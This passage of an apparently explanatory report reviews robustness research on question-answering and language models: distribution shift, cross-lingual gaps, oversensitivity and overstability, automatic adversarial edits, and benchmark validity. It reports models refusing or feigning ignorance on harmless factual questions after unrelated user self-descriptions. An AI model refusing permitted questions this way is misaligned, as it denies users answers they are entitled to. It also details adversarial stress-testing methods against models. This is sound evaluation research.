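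The new Wikipedia set comes from almost the same distribution as the original, so a large drop in scores would have pointed to overfitting. The models lost only 1.5 F1 points on average. Overfitting should also have made the new scores level off among the best models, which were the most recent and benefited most from earlier results, but the new scores rose almost in a straight line with the old ones. The top models lost slightly more than the weakest, but the researchers answered questions themselves and lost 2.7 points, as much as the best model. The new questions are therefore probably a little harder, or their reference answers a little less reliable.

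Because the adaptivity gap was close to zero and the procedure was unchanged, the researchers could attribute drops on the other three sets to the source of the text. Models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 on the same sets. The models' exact-match scores fell further than their F1 scores, by about 25 points on Amazon.

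| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

XLNet-123 is a variant of XLNet, a pre-trained model that followed BERT. The researchers did almost as well on questions about Amazon reviews as on the new Wikipedia questions, so the reviews are not much harder for a careful reader. BiDAF's score fell another 20 points on the reviews.

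### What the straight line means

Plotting models' scores on a new test set against their SQuAD scores gives points close to a straight line. For Amazon the line has a slope of 1.36, so a model that scores 10 points higher than another on SQuAD is predicted to score 13.6 points higher on Amazon, making its drop 3.6 points smaller. The slope is 1.19 for Reddit and 1.02 for the New York Times. The lines account for between 89% and 97% of the variation in scores on these three sets, compared with 73% on the adversarial AddSent questions, so a SQuAD score is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar text than on text written to mislead the model.

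Whether better models are also more robust depends on the scale. A slope above 1 suggests that they are, but the better model's shortfall from a perfect score grows by a larger factor. BERT-Large falls short by 7.3 points on SQuAD and by 19.2 on Amazon, 2.6 times as much, while BiDAF's shortfall grows from 22.8 to 43.8, or 1.9 times. Miller and colleagues also plotted the scores on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 100, where each further point is harder to gain. The scores fit a line better on that scale, and the slope for Amazon is 0.95, so the stronger models have no extra robustness.

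The line is also a fairer way to judge a model than the raw drop. A model that scores 85 on SQuAD is expected to lose a certain amount on Amazon, and it is unusually robust only if it loses less than that and so lands above the line. People are far above the line on every new source. XLNet is well below it on the New York Times, where it lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match, so its answers evidently overlapped with the right ones much more often than they matched them exactly. Cleaning up unusual punctuation did not fix this problem, and XLNet-123 did not have it.

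Miller and colleagues could not explain why Reddit and Amazon are so much harder for models than the New York Times. They checked whether the new sets contain more questions of the kinds that models already get wrong on SQuAD. The mix of answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, where models actually lost 14.0. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points. About 20% of the Reddit questions require outside knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 8% in SQuAD, but this difference predicted almost none of the loss. Removing badly written questions from the Amazon set left the average score unchanged.

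### Training on several datasets at once

One possible remedy is to train on more varied questions. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, by Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), describes a competition that tested this. Ten teams trained extractive models on six datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers scored them on twelve others. The teams had sample questions from six of the twelve and did not know what the other six were. Baidu's system won with an average F1 of 72.5 on the twelve, compared with 84.1 on new questions from the six training datasets. The organisers' own BERT-Large model scored 61.8 on the twelve and 76.3 on the training datasets.

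Unlike the Amazon drop, the winner's 11.6-point gap can't be attributed to unfamiliar data alone, because the two groups of datasets differ in too many ways. The passages come from science abstracts, film plots, children's stories and lecture transcripts. Exam writers wrote some of the questions, crowdworkers wrote others, and a program built one set from templates. In some datasets the question's author could see the passage, while in others a search system found a passage afterwards. The organisers also turned several multiple-choice tests into extractive ones by removing the options, which can leave a question with more than one right answer.

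The results suggest that the difficulty of a dataset matters a great deal. The winner scored higher on the six datasets that were completely hidden (76.1) than on the six that came with samples (68.9), whereas unfamiliarity alone would produce the opposite. Its scores on individual datasets ranged from 53.5 on school reading exams to 89.0 on the template questions. The organisers also trained their BERT-Large model on samples from each of six target datasets, but this raised its average on them by only 4.6 points. Either the samples were too small or those datasets are hard even for a model trained on them. Human scores also vary between datasets. Miller and colleagues note a difference of 10 F1 points between SQuAD and a dataset of news questions.

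Miller and colleagues also ran some of the competition's models on their own four sets, where only the source of the text differs. Apple's entry, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, and was well above the line. Many of the other entries had trained on the same six datasets but stayed close to the line. So more varied training questions can help, but not reliably, and even Delphi scored well below people.

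### How far broad pre-training has narrowed the gap

Pre-training reduced the loss on Amazon reviews from 21.0 points for BiDAF to 11.9 for BERT-Large. A later model, trained on real SQuAD questions in *Generative Data Augmentation using LLMs improves Distributional Robustness in Question Answering* (2023), lost slightly less, 10.5 points. It scored 90.4 on SQuAD, 86.4 on the New York Times, 80.1 on Reddit and 79.9 on Amazon. Training on machine-generated data instead cut the Amazon loss to 7.1 points, but mostly because the SQuAD score fell to 79.5. The Amazon score also fell, to 72.4.

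A much larger comparison suggests that pre-training mainly raised accuracy on new datasets by about as much as the gain on SQuAD would predict. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. They call a model's height above the line for fully fine-tuned models its effective robustness. Model design made no difference to effective robustness, and the number of parameters was not strongly related to it. Two training methods intended to improve robustness also had no noticeable effect.

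The exceptions were models with little or no training on SQuAD. Some received only a passage and a question (zero-shot), and others also received a few worked examples in the input, without any change to their parameters (in-context learning). Both kinds were well above the line. But the best in-context model and the best fine-tuned model had similar average scores on the 15 other datasets, while the fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. The accuracy that fine-tuning added on SQuAD did not carry over to the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples grew.

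Current language models are tuned to follow all kinds of instructions, so they resemble the in-context models more than they do models trained specifically on SQuAD. Their training data probably includes text from Wikipedia, newspapers, Reddit and Amazon, and possibly the test questions themselves, so researchers who want unfamiliar material now tend to change one thing about an existing question, most often its language.

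### The same question in another language

The closest recent counterpart to the Miller experiment is *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026), which tested five language models with the same questions about 150 articles and changed only the language of the article, using professional translations. The models always answered in English. On the harder open-ended questions, all five models lost accuracy, and their average F1 fell from 45.6 with the English article to 37.8 across the other languages, a loss of about 17%.

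Most of that loss appears even in a language with plenty of training data, since the loss for Portuguese was 6.1 points. The loss tended to be larger for languages with fewer online resources, though it was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese. It was also about twice as large on questions that people had written for readers of the articles as on machine-written ones. F1 agreed only weakly with human ratings here. When people compared pairs of answers without being told the language of the article, they preferred the one from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference.

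Accuracy gaps between languages can come from flaws in the test rather than the model. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90% on a test in English and lost 17.6% and 15.2% in French. French has abundant training data, and models from different developers did poorly in French but well in Russian, which suggests that something was wrong with the French questions. The paper's subtitle attributes skewed results of this kind to translation errors and evaluation details. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that, on a comprehension task in 12 languages, all three models did better in several Romance languages than in English, including some with fewer resources than English. The models were below human level in every language.

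In the least-resourced languages, the losses are so large and frequent that translation errors are unlikely to explain all of them. On a test of linguistic ability where guessing gives 50%, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports 98.9% for Gemma 4 in the best-resourced languages, and between 60% and 69% for every model family in the least-resourced ones. Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, asked eight models 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian and found a gap of 13.8 to 16.7 percentage points, though the set of questions is small. The models' answers in Kazakh and Mongolian were still fluent, so a reader would have had little warning that their content was worse.

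Translating text into English can recover part of the accuracy lost on other languages, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested models on checking claims against supplied evidence. A Llama model was right 80% of the time in English, 18% in Romanian and 25% in Greek. After machine translation into English, its accuracy rose to 51% for Romanian and 64% for Greek. A Qwen model gained only 8 points for Romanian and 4 for Greek.

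### Specialist fields and facts newer than the training data

Specialist subjects seem to widen the gap between languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that when models reasoned in the language of the question, the gap between English and other languages was much larger on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, than on school mathematics. In medicine, *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models in nine languages, and average accuracy was highest in English. The best open model, Qwen3-32B, scored 21.7 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages.

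*CLINIC*, a medical benchmark by Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), tests 13 models in 15 languages and covers both unfamiliar styles and unfamiliar languages. When the researchers reworded multiple-choice questions in a patient's everyday language, no model lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. Between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, accuracy fell from 80% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 76% to 59% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this drop may again come from the questions, since reviewers rated the Swahili and Somali translations at about 3.4 out of 5. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 did better in the poorly resourced languages, which differences in comprehension can't easily explain.

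New facts are a different problem, and their difficulty depends on whether the model has a passage to read. With a passage, a question about a recent event is still a reading task. da Silva and Eicher found that the loss from changing the language was only slightly larger for articles published after a model's training cutoff, so memorised articles probably do not explain their result. Without a passage that settles the question, a model can be right only by luck, and the best response is to decline to answer.

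Ghosh and colleagues tested models on real drugs that regulators approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended. They inserted the drugs' names into medical passages, wrote questions about them, and told the models to decline if they did not know the drug. The three proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini, declined in about 90% of cases or more in every language group. The ten open models declined in between 18% and 77% of cases, and in the rest they mostly answered questions about a drug they had no information on. The test measures willingness to decline more than knowledge, so a model that is cautious about everything would also score well.

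Models fine-tuned on medical text were among the worst at declining to answer. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the developers trained these models mainly to answer clinical questions and gave less attention to when they should refuse. The models were also probably much smaller than the proprietary ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of medical training from that of size.

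## Does the answer change when the question changes, and stay when it does not?

Some small edits to a question change the right answer and others don't. Zhou and colleagues illustrate both with a passage in which New York has been the largest American city since the 1790s and Philadelphia had the most people in the 1780s. The answer to "Which city in America is the largest in 1790s?" is New York, and it stays the same if the question is reworded to say "the U.S." and "the nineties of the 18th century". The answer becomes Philadelphia if the question asks about the 1780s, and the passage contains no answer if the question asks about Canada. An oversensitive model gets the reworded question wrong, while an overstable model still answers New York when the question is about the 1780s or Canada.

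Most tests check for only one of these errors, so a model can easily pass them for the wrong reason. A model that answered "New York" to every question would pass any test made only of rewordings, and a model that always declined to answer would pass any test made only of unanswerable questions.

### Rewordings that leave the answer alone

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used machine translation to find rewordings that break a model. Their program translates a question into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many paraphrases. A paraphrase x′ of a question x counts as a failure if

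SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′),

where SemEq is 1 when the two questions mean the same and f is the model's answer. The program estimates SemEq from the translation probabilities, with a cut-off that the researchers set using crowdworkers' judgments. It then generalises the successful paraphrases into find-and-replace rules. It looks for rules that change many answers without duplicating each other, and that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time.

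Shortening "What is", "What has" and similar openings to "What's" turned 2% of a reading-comprehension model's correct answers into wrong ones. When asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct", but with "What's been" it answered only "teacher misconduct". Adding "So" to the start of certain questions also made about 2% of correct answers wrong, as did adding "And". Adding a second question mark made 3% wrong. The model answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but "How long is the Rhine??" with "more than 1,050,000".

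These percentages are small, but people often write this way. It is also debatable whether some of the changed answers are wrong. For example, one rule changed the answer to a question about another name for the oncorhynchus from "chum salmon" to "keta", which is the second word of the chum salmon's scientific name.

A model that answered questions about images had similar faults. Four rules, one of which changed "color" to "colour", together broke more than 10% of its predictions. Replacing "What" with "Which" broke 3.9%, probably because no training question began with "Which". Given ten attempts per question, people found a paraphrase that kept the meaning and broke the image model in 34% of cases, about as often as the program did (36%). When people chose from the program's five best suggestions, they succeeded in 45% of cases.

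Typing errors can have the same effect. Changing "has" to "haL" in the publicity question also produced "teacher misconduct". Ribeiro and colleagues consider this a weaker test because the typo makes the question nonsensical, although most readers would still understand a question with one wrong letter.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, edited the passage instead of the question and left the answer within it unchanged. Replacing a quarter of the other characters with Unicode characters that look identical to a person caused more errors than replacing a quarter of the words with similar ones or having a program paraphrase the sentences. Ordinary paraphrasing did little harm, so they also found the five words whose removal most affected the model's confidence and made the program paraphrase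 without them. This lowered F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions from 90.0 to 84.6.

Part of that loss may come from bad paraphrases. In one example the question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", and the paraphrased passage no longer mentions 105 receptions. Even untargeted paraphrases kept the original meaning in only 83% of the passages that people checked.

Large language models are also sensitive to wording, and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. Each layer of a language model represents the prompt as a list of numbers. If two prompts with the same meaning have the lists h₀ and h₁, then approximately

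|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Here π(y | h) is the probability of the correct next token y. The first factor on the right measures how quickly the log probability changes as the list changes, and the second is the distance between the two lists. As an invented example, if these were 0.1 and 5, the log probability could change by at most 0.5, so a probability of 0.5 could fall no lower than about 0.3.

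Liu and Chu found that most layers of an image classifier moved pictures of the same class closer together. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the distance between the model's representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, which loosened the limit on how much the probability could change. Forcing the two representations to be equal at a chosen layer made the model less sensitive to wording. But a loose limit allows a large change without causing one. The formula is also least accurate when the representations are far apart, as they are in the late layers, and Liu and Chu tested only models with at most 4 billion parameters.

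### Searching for a changed question that keeps the old answer

Welbl and colleagues looked for the opposite error, overstability. Earlier work had shown that models often keep their answer after most of the question's words are removed, but it is unclear what a model should do with such a fragment. Welbl and colleagues therefore searched for altered questions that a person could have asked.

Their program changes a question by swapping a name for another of the same type, such as "Italy" for "Las Vegas", or a word for another with the same part of speech, such as "patronized" for "betrayed". It takes the replacements from the paragraphs used to train the model, which contain on average 5,126 names of each type and 2,337 words for each part of speech. If x is the original question with its passage, x′ the altered version and ŷ the model's original answer, the search succeeds when

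P(ŷ | x′) > P(ŷ | x).

A swap succeeds only if the model gives its old answer a higher probability than before, which is stricter than requiring it to repeat the answer. If no single swap works, the program keeps the five most promising questions and makes another swap in each. The largest search reported for names ran for up to six rounds and tried up to 256 random replacements at a time, for at most 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 model runs per question. For the question about Fort Caroline, one successful version was "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?"

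The attacks targeted a large BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0. Of the questions the model answered, swapping names succeeded on 34% with the smallest search and 54.7% with the largest. Swapping other words succeeded on more than 60% with the smallest search and up to 95% with a larger one.

Many of the altered questions were faulty, however. Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful alterations of each kind and judged 84% of the name swaps and 51% of the word swaps to be proper questions with a different answer or none. The rest were ungrammatical, made no sense (such as "Who built the monks?") or still had the original answer. If these shares hold for all the successes, the true rate is about 46% for names and 48% for other words, which are much closer together than the raw rates.

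The same model type was more vulnerable when trained on SQuAD 1.1, with the smallest search with names succeeding on 70% of questions instead of 34%. Some of that difference is inevitable, because a SQuAD 1.1 model cannot decline to answer.

The search succeeded more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, whose average probability was 72.9% on the vulnerable questions and 83.8% on the others. Questions beginning with "What" were less vulnerable than most, possibly because "who" or "where" lets a model pick a person or a place without using the rest of the question. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, was vulnerable on only 34.5% of questions, but BERT failed on 90.7% of those. Evidently the two models are vulnerable on many of the same questions, though RoBERTa is vulnerable on fewer.

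People can also write the changed questions by hand. In the "contrast sets" that Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, annotators make small edits to test examples, usually changing the right answer. The 1780s version of the question about American cities would suit such a set. Hand-written edits avoid most of the broken questions that Welbl and colleagues' program produced, but they take annotators' time.

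### Both errors on one dataset

*DuReader_robust*, the Chinese test set with a part for each error, draws on questions that people typed into the search engine Baidu. One part has about 1,200 reworded questions, whose answers should stay the same. Another has about 800 questions that linguists wrote about existing passages. As a trap, each of these shares many words with text in the passage that does not answer it.

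In one passage, opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. When asked "Which is more expensive, clear amber or opaque amber?", a BERT model correctly answered opaque amber. When asked "Which has the higher price, opaque amber or clear amber?", it answered clear amber. Both times it chose the amber named second, though one example cannot show that it generally does this. In a trap example, a passage says people used to think the string for tying rice dumplings came from hemp leaves, but it comes from palm trees. When asked where the string comes from, BERT answered hemp leaves.

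The table gives F1 scores, except in the last column.

| Model | Ordinary test questions | Reworded questions | Questions with a trap | Share of rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 80.9 | 69.3 | 38.4 | 22.7% |
| ERNIE 1.0 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 38.3 | 19.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.2 | 75.2 | 47.0 | 16.4% |

The selection of questions exaggerates both kinds of loss. The dataset includes a trap question only if a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa got it wrong, and half of the reworded questions were chosen because one of those models changed its answer. BERT was not used to select questions, so its scores are a fairer guide, but it still lost more than 42 points on the traps and about 12 on the rewordings. People scored 89.8 on ordinary questions and 86.4 on the whole set of difficult ones, which also includes questions from education and finance.

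The models changed their answers more often when a rewording replaced more of the original words. They scored lower on trap questions when the trap shared more words with the question. Both patterns would be expected from models that rely heavily on matching words.

### Facts that users state about themselves

Chatbot users often mention their job or interests before asking a question. These details should not affect the answer to a factual question, so they provide a natural test of oversensitivity in large language models. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short self-description before questions from five datasets and gave them to six models released in 2024 and early 2025. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a chronobiologist in training asking about a pioneer of that field, while others were unrelated, such as an aspiring shipbroker asking the same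 question. The models had a standing instruction to act as objective question-answering assistants.

The largest losses were on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No description | Fitting description | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
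| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

Claude Sonnet 3 scored 18.1%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options, which suggests that it often gave no answer. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description of the user changed whether the response was correct. In 868 of them the model claimed not to know, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model correctly answered Greece when asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli. When the user also claimed to be a skilled safecracker, it replied that it could not help with illegal activities.

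Sonnet 3 also fell from 87.6% to 60.0% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while the other five models barely changed. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, an unrelated description made no statistically significant difference to any model. Some descriptions did affect the stronger models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 31.5% to 14.5% when the description suggested a gullible user and to 16.0% when it suggested a sceptical one. Losses were generally larger without the standing instruction. With unrelated descriptions, Sonnet 3 lost 89% of its SimpleQA accuracy without the instruction and 58% with it.

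### New numbers in the same problem

Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem changes the answer but not the method, so a model that understands the method should solve both versions. *GSM-Symbolic*, the 2024 paper that introduced the kiwi problem, tested this by turning school problems from GSM8K into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. The effect on the best models was limited. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the new versions before the irrelevant remark was added, so the new numbers can have lowered its score by at most about 5 points.

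Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the renumbering. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so she sells 48 + 48/2 = 72. A language model extracts this formula, and a program checks that it gives the known answer. The language model then proposes new numbers and lists the exact words to replace, and the program makes the replacements and calculates the new answer. In the new version, Natalia sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

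The researchers started with problems that gpt-oss-120b had solved and discarded any whose renumbered version failed an automatic check. This left 732 GSM8K problems, or 39% of the starting set. On these, gpt-oss-120b scored 87.8%, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.6%, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 74.2%. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two sets of shorter and more regular problems, all three models scored between 96.6% and 100%.

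Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops of 12 to 26 points from 100%. Only gpt-oss-120b's 12-point drop is measured against the model's own earlier results, because the other two models had not necessarily solved the original problems. On 2,000 ordinary GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.0% and Gemma 4 scored 81.4%, so their real losses are probably much smaller than the reported 19 and 26 points. Even gpt-oss-120b would probably score below 100% on a second try at the original problems, since models do not always repeat a correct answer. The automatic check may also have missed some faulty problems, most likely in GSM8K, where it rejected the most.

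A model can get a renumbered problem wrong because of overstability or because of a mistake in arithmetic. If it answers 72 to the new Natalia problem, it has kept the old answer, but if it answers 35, it has probably made an arithmetic mistake. Accuracy figures do not separate these cases. Barker and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute much of the drop in accuracy on problems with new numbers to arithmetic mistakes, especially when the numbers are large.

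### Why curing one error can worsen the other

Suppose a model answers whenever the question is similar enough to a sentence in the passage. Zhou and colleagues point out that models represent "America" and "Canada" by similar lists of numbers, but "1790s" and "nineties of the 18th century" by very different ones. The Canada question might therefore have a similarity of 0.95 to the sentence about New York, and the reworded question only 0.80 (invented figures). With a threshold of 0.7, the model wrongly answers the Canada question. With a threshold of 0.97, it declines both questions, though it should answer the reworded one. No threshold gets both right, so the model needs a better way of judging similarity.

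Zhou and colleagues tested whether training has this effect. They trained BERT on different mixtures of examples and measured its F1 score on passages with a distractor, which test overstability, and on examples with words replaced by synonyms, which test oversensitivity.

| Training examples | Passages with a distractor | Synonym replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 73.1 |
| Only distractors and unanswerable questions | 77.8 | 26.4 |
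| Only synonym replacements | 48.8 | 79.9 |
| All of these | 84.1 | 76.5 |

Training against overstability alone lowered BERT's score on synonym replacements by 47 points. That figure probably overstates the tradeoff, because the training set had no ordinary questions. Its answerable examples had a distractor in the passage and the rest had no answer, so BERT could have learned to decline to answer whenever it found no distractor. Training only on synonym replacements did not hurt BERT on distractors, but it lowered the distractor scores of the older models R-Net and Mnemonic Reader by 4.5 and 6.4 points.

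BERT improved on both the distractor and synonym tests when it trained on all the data, although its score on ordinary questions fell from 82.7 to 79.0. With the same training, R-Net and Mnemonic Reader gained about 27 points on distractors but lost 2 to 3 points on synonyms. So a model can improve on one test without getting worse on the other, but it may need to train on examples of both kinds, and weaker models may still get slightly worse on one test.

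Welbl and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off. They added questions with randomly swapped names to BERT's training data and labelled them unanswerable. The success rate of their largest search with names fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and the overall F1 score stayed at 76.5. But the model had become more likely to decline, including when it should have answered, so its score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2 while its score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7.

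Ribeiro and colleagues report that they reduced oversensitivity with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. They retrained the image model on questions rewritten by their rules, and the share of its correct answers that those rules could make incorrect fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. However, they did not test whether the retrained model still changed its answer when the question's meaning changed, so it may have become less sensitive to those changes too.

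Zhou and colleagues' own remedy adds outside knowledge about words. Their program pairs names and words in the question with those in the sentence containing a possible answer, and looks up whether each pair means the same thing. Matching pairs raise the probability of that answer, and conflicting pairs, such as 1780s and 1790s, lower it. This raised the score on synonym replacements from 26.4 to 66.1 for the BERT model trained only on distractors and unanswerable questions, which is still below the 73.1 BERT reached with ordinary training. Of 100 remaining errors they examined, 71 came from the language tools the method relies on, which failed, for example, to recognise "15 June 1520" as a single date.

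## What can scores on robustness benchmarks show?

Many of the scores reported so far come from test sets that any researcher can reuse. The table compares eight well-known ones, including three not yet discussed in this report. AdversarialQA (2020) consists of questions that crowdworkers wrote while trying to make a model answer incorrectly. AbstentionBench (2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions a model should decline to answer. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues built AdvGLUE by applying 14 kinds of attack to GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

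| Benchmark | What differs from ordinary questions | Who checked the answers | Does the test adapt to the model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD (2017) | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Crowdworkers | AddSent does, by keeping the worst of up to five sentences; AddOneSent does not | F1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | Some questions that the passage does not answer | Further crowdworkers, who answered the test questions | No | F1 and exact match, with credit for a correct "no answer" |
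| MRQA (2019) | Twelve datasets that the models did not train on | The makers of each dataset | No | F1 |
| SQuAD shift sets (2020) | Passages from a new source | Crowdworkers, and the researchers on a sample | No | F1 and exact match |
| Contrast sets (2020) | Small hand-written edits, which usually change the answer | The experts who wrote the edits | No | Accuracy, and the share of groups with every version right |
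| AdversarialQA (2020) | Questions written to beat a model | Other crowdworkers | Only while the questions were being collected | F1 |
| AdvGLUE (2021) | Typos, synonyms, reworded sentences and distracting text | Five crowdworkers for each reworded item | No, but its makers kept items that fooled three earlier models | Accuracy, plus F1 on one task |
| AbstentionBench (2025) | Questions that a model should decline | The makers of each dataset | No | Share of such questions declined, as judged by a language model |

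### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Apart from AddSent, these tests use the same questions for every model, so they can't measure how a model would do against someone who tries several versions of a question until the model gets one wrong.

Let A(x) be the set of allowed versions of a question x, including x itself, where every version has a known right answer. Let c(x′) be 1 if the model answers version x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. Over n questions,

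average-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σₓ [mean of c(x′) over all x′ in A(x)]

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σₓ [minimum of c(x′) over all x′ in A(x)]

In the worst case a question counts only if the model gets every version right, because an attacker needs just one that fails.

Suppose a model takes a test of ten questions with five versions each (invented figures). It gets every version of six questions right, four of the five versions of another three, and no version of the last. Its average-case accuracy is (30 + 12) / 50 = 84%, and its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it gets right in every version, is 60%. On a fixed test, which uses one version of each question, the model could score between 60% and 90%, depending on which versions the test's makers chose. It can't score below 60%, because it gets six questions right in any version. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore an upper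 bound on worst-case accuracy for the same questions. *MultiQ&A* (2025) reports both ends of this range, as worst-case and best-case robustness, for GPT-3.5-turbo.

A worst-case score also depends on how many versions of each input the attacker may try. If each of 50 versions independently had a 2% chance of turning a correct answer wrong, 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of the correct answers would stay correct on all 50. People also score lower when only their worst result counts, as they did under AddSent.

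*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the average instead, because researchers can estimate it by sampling and it better reflects typical failure rates after deployment. The average is a reasonable choice when nobody is attacking the system. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random edits to prompts lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested, though one model's drop was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and 35.68% for the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

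An average score can hide the fact that a model handles lightly edited questions well but fails on heavily edited ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) therefore estimates the size of each edit and reports a second score, Stability, which gives larger edits more weight. If a model's accuracy is well above its Stability, its errors are concentrated among the heavily edited questions.

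### How many automatic attacks are invalid?

All of these scores are valid only if the answer key is still right after the edit. AdvGLUE provides some of the most detailed evidence on how often automatic attacks make the key wrong.

QNLI, one of the five tasks in AdvGLUE, reuses SQuAD questions and asks whether a given sentence contains the answer. In one example the question is "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?", and the sentence breaks off just before the number. Splitting the word "huge" in the sentence into "hu ge" made the BERT and RoBERTa models wrongly classify the sentence as containing the answer. Adding a random web link to the question had the same effect.

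Five of the 14 attacks change words, and five reword sentences or add irrelevant text. The other four are sets of examples that people wrote by hand or from templates, including some sentences from Adversarial SQuAD. Wang and colleagues ran the word-changing attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if it fooled all three models and the attack had changed no more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example, and it was kept if at least four chose the original label.

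Of every 100 successful word-changing attacks on QNLI, 64 failed to fool the other models, 19 changed too many words, 9 were examples on which the crowdworkers disagreed, and 3 were examples to which they gave a different label, leaving 5. The paper's abstract describes around 90% of attacks as changing the meaning or misleading the crowdworkers, but most of the rejected examples never reached them. The crowdworkers rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw, depending on the task.

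Some of these rejections reflect ordinary disagreement. On unaltered examples, the average crowdworker chose the correct label 85.6% of the time for QNLI and 80.4% for MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If crowdworkers' errors were independent, about 15% of unaltered QNLI examples and 25% of unaltered MNLI examples would fail the same check. The rejection rates for the attacked examples were 70% and 71%, so the attacks produced many invalid examples.

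Searching for failures makes this problem worse. In an invented example, a program makes 1,000 edits, and 50 of them accidentally change the right answer. If the model's answer counts as wrong on 40 of those 50 and on 60 of the 950 valid edits, 40% of its apparent failures are mistakes in the test. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) avoided such a search in *Brittlebench* by applying typos, extra spaces, added text and paraphrases to eight existing benchmarks, regardless of the effect on the model. A language model checked samples of every kind of edit, and three experts checked samples of the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information.

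### Items chosen because a model failed on them

ELECTRA-large averaged 93.16 on ordinary GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. BERT fell from 85.76 to 33.68, which is worse than random guessing. These drops partly result from how Wang and colleagues chose the items. The BERT they tested was a retrained copy of one of the models that the word-changing attacks had to fool, so a very low score was likely. The gap between the two scores therefore does not estimate how often an attack on a random GLUE question would succeed.

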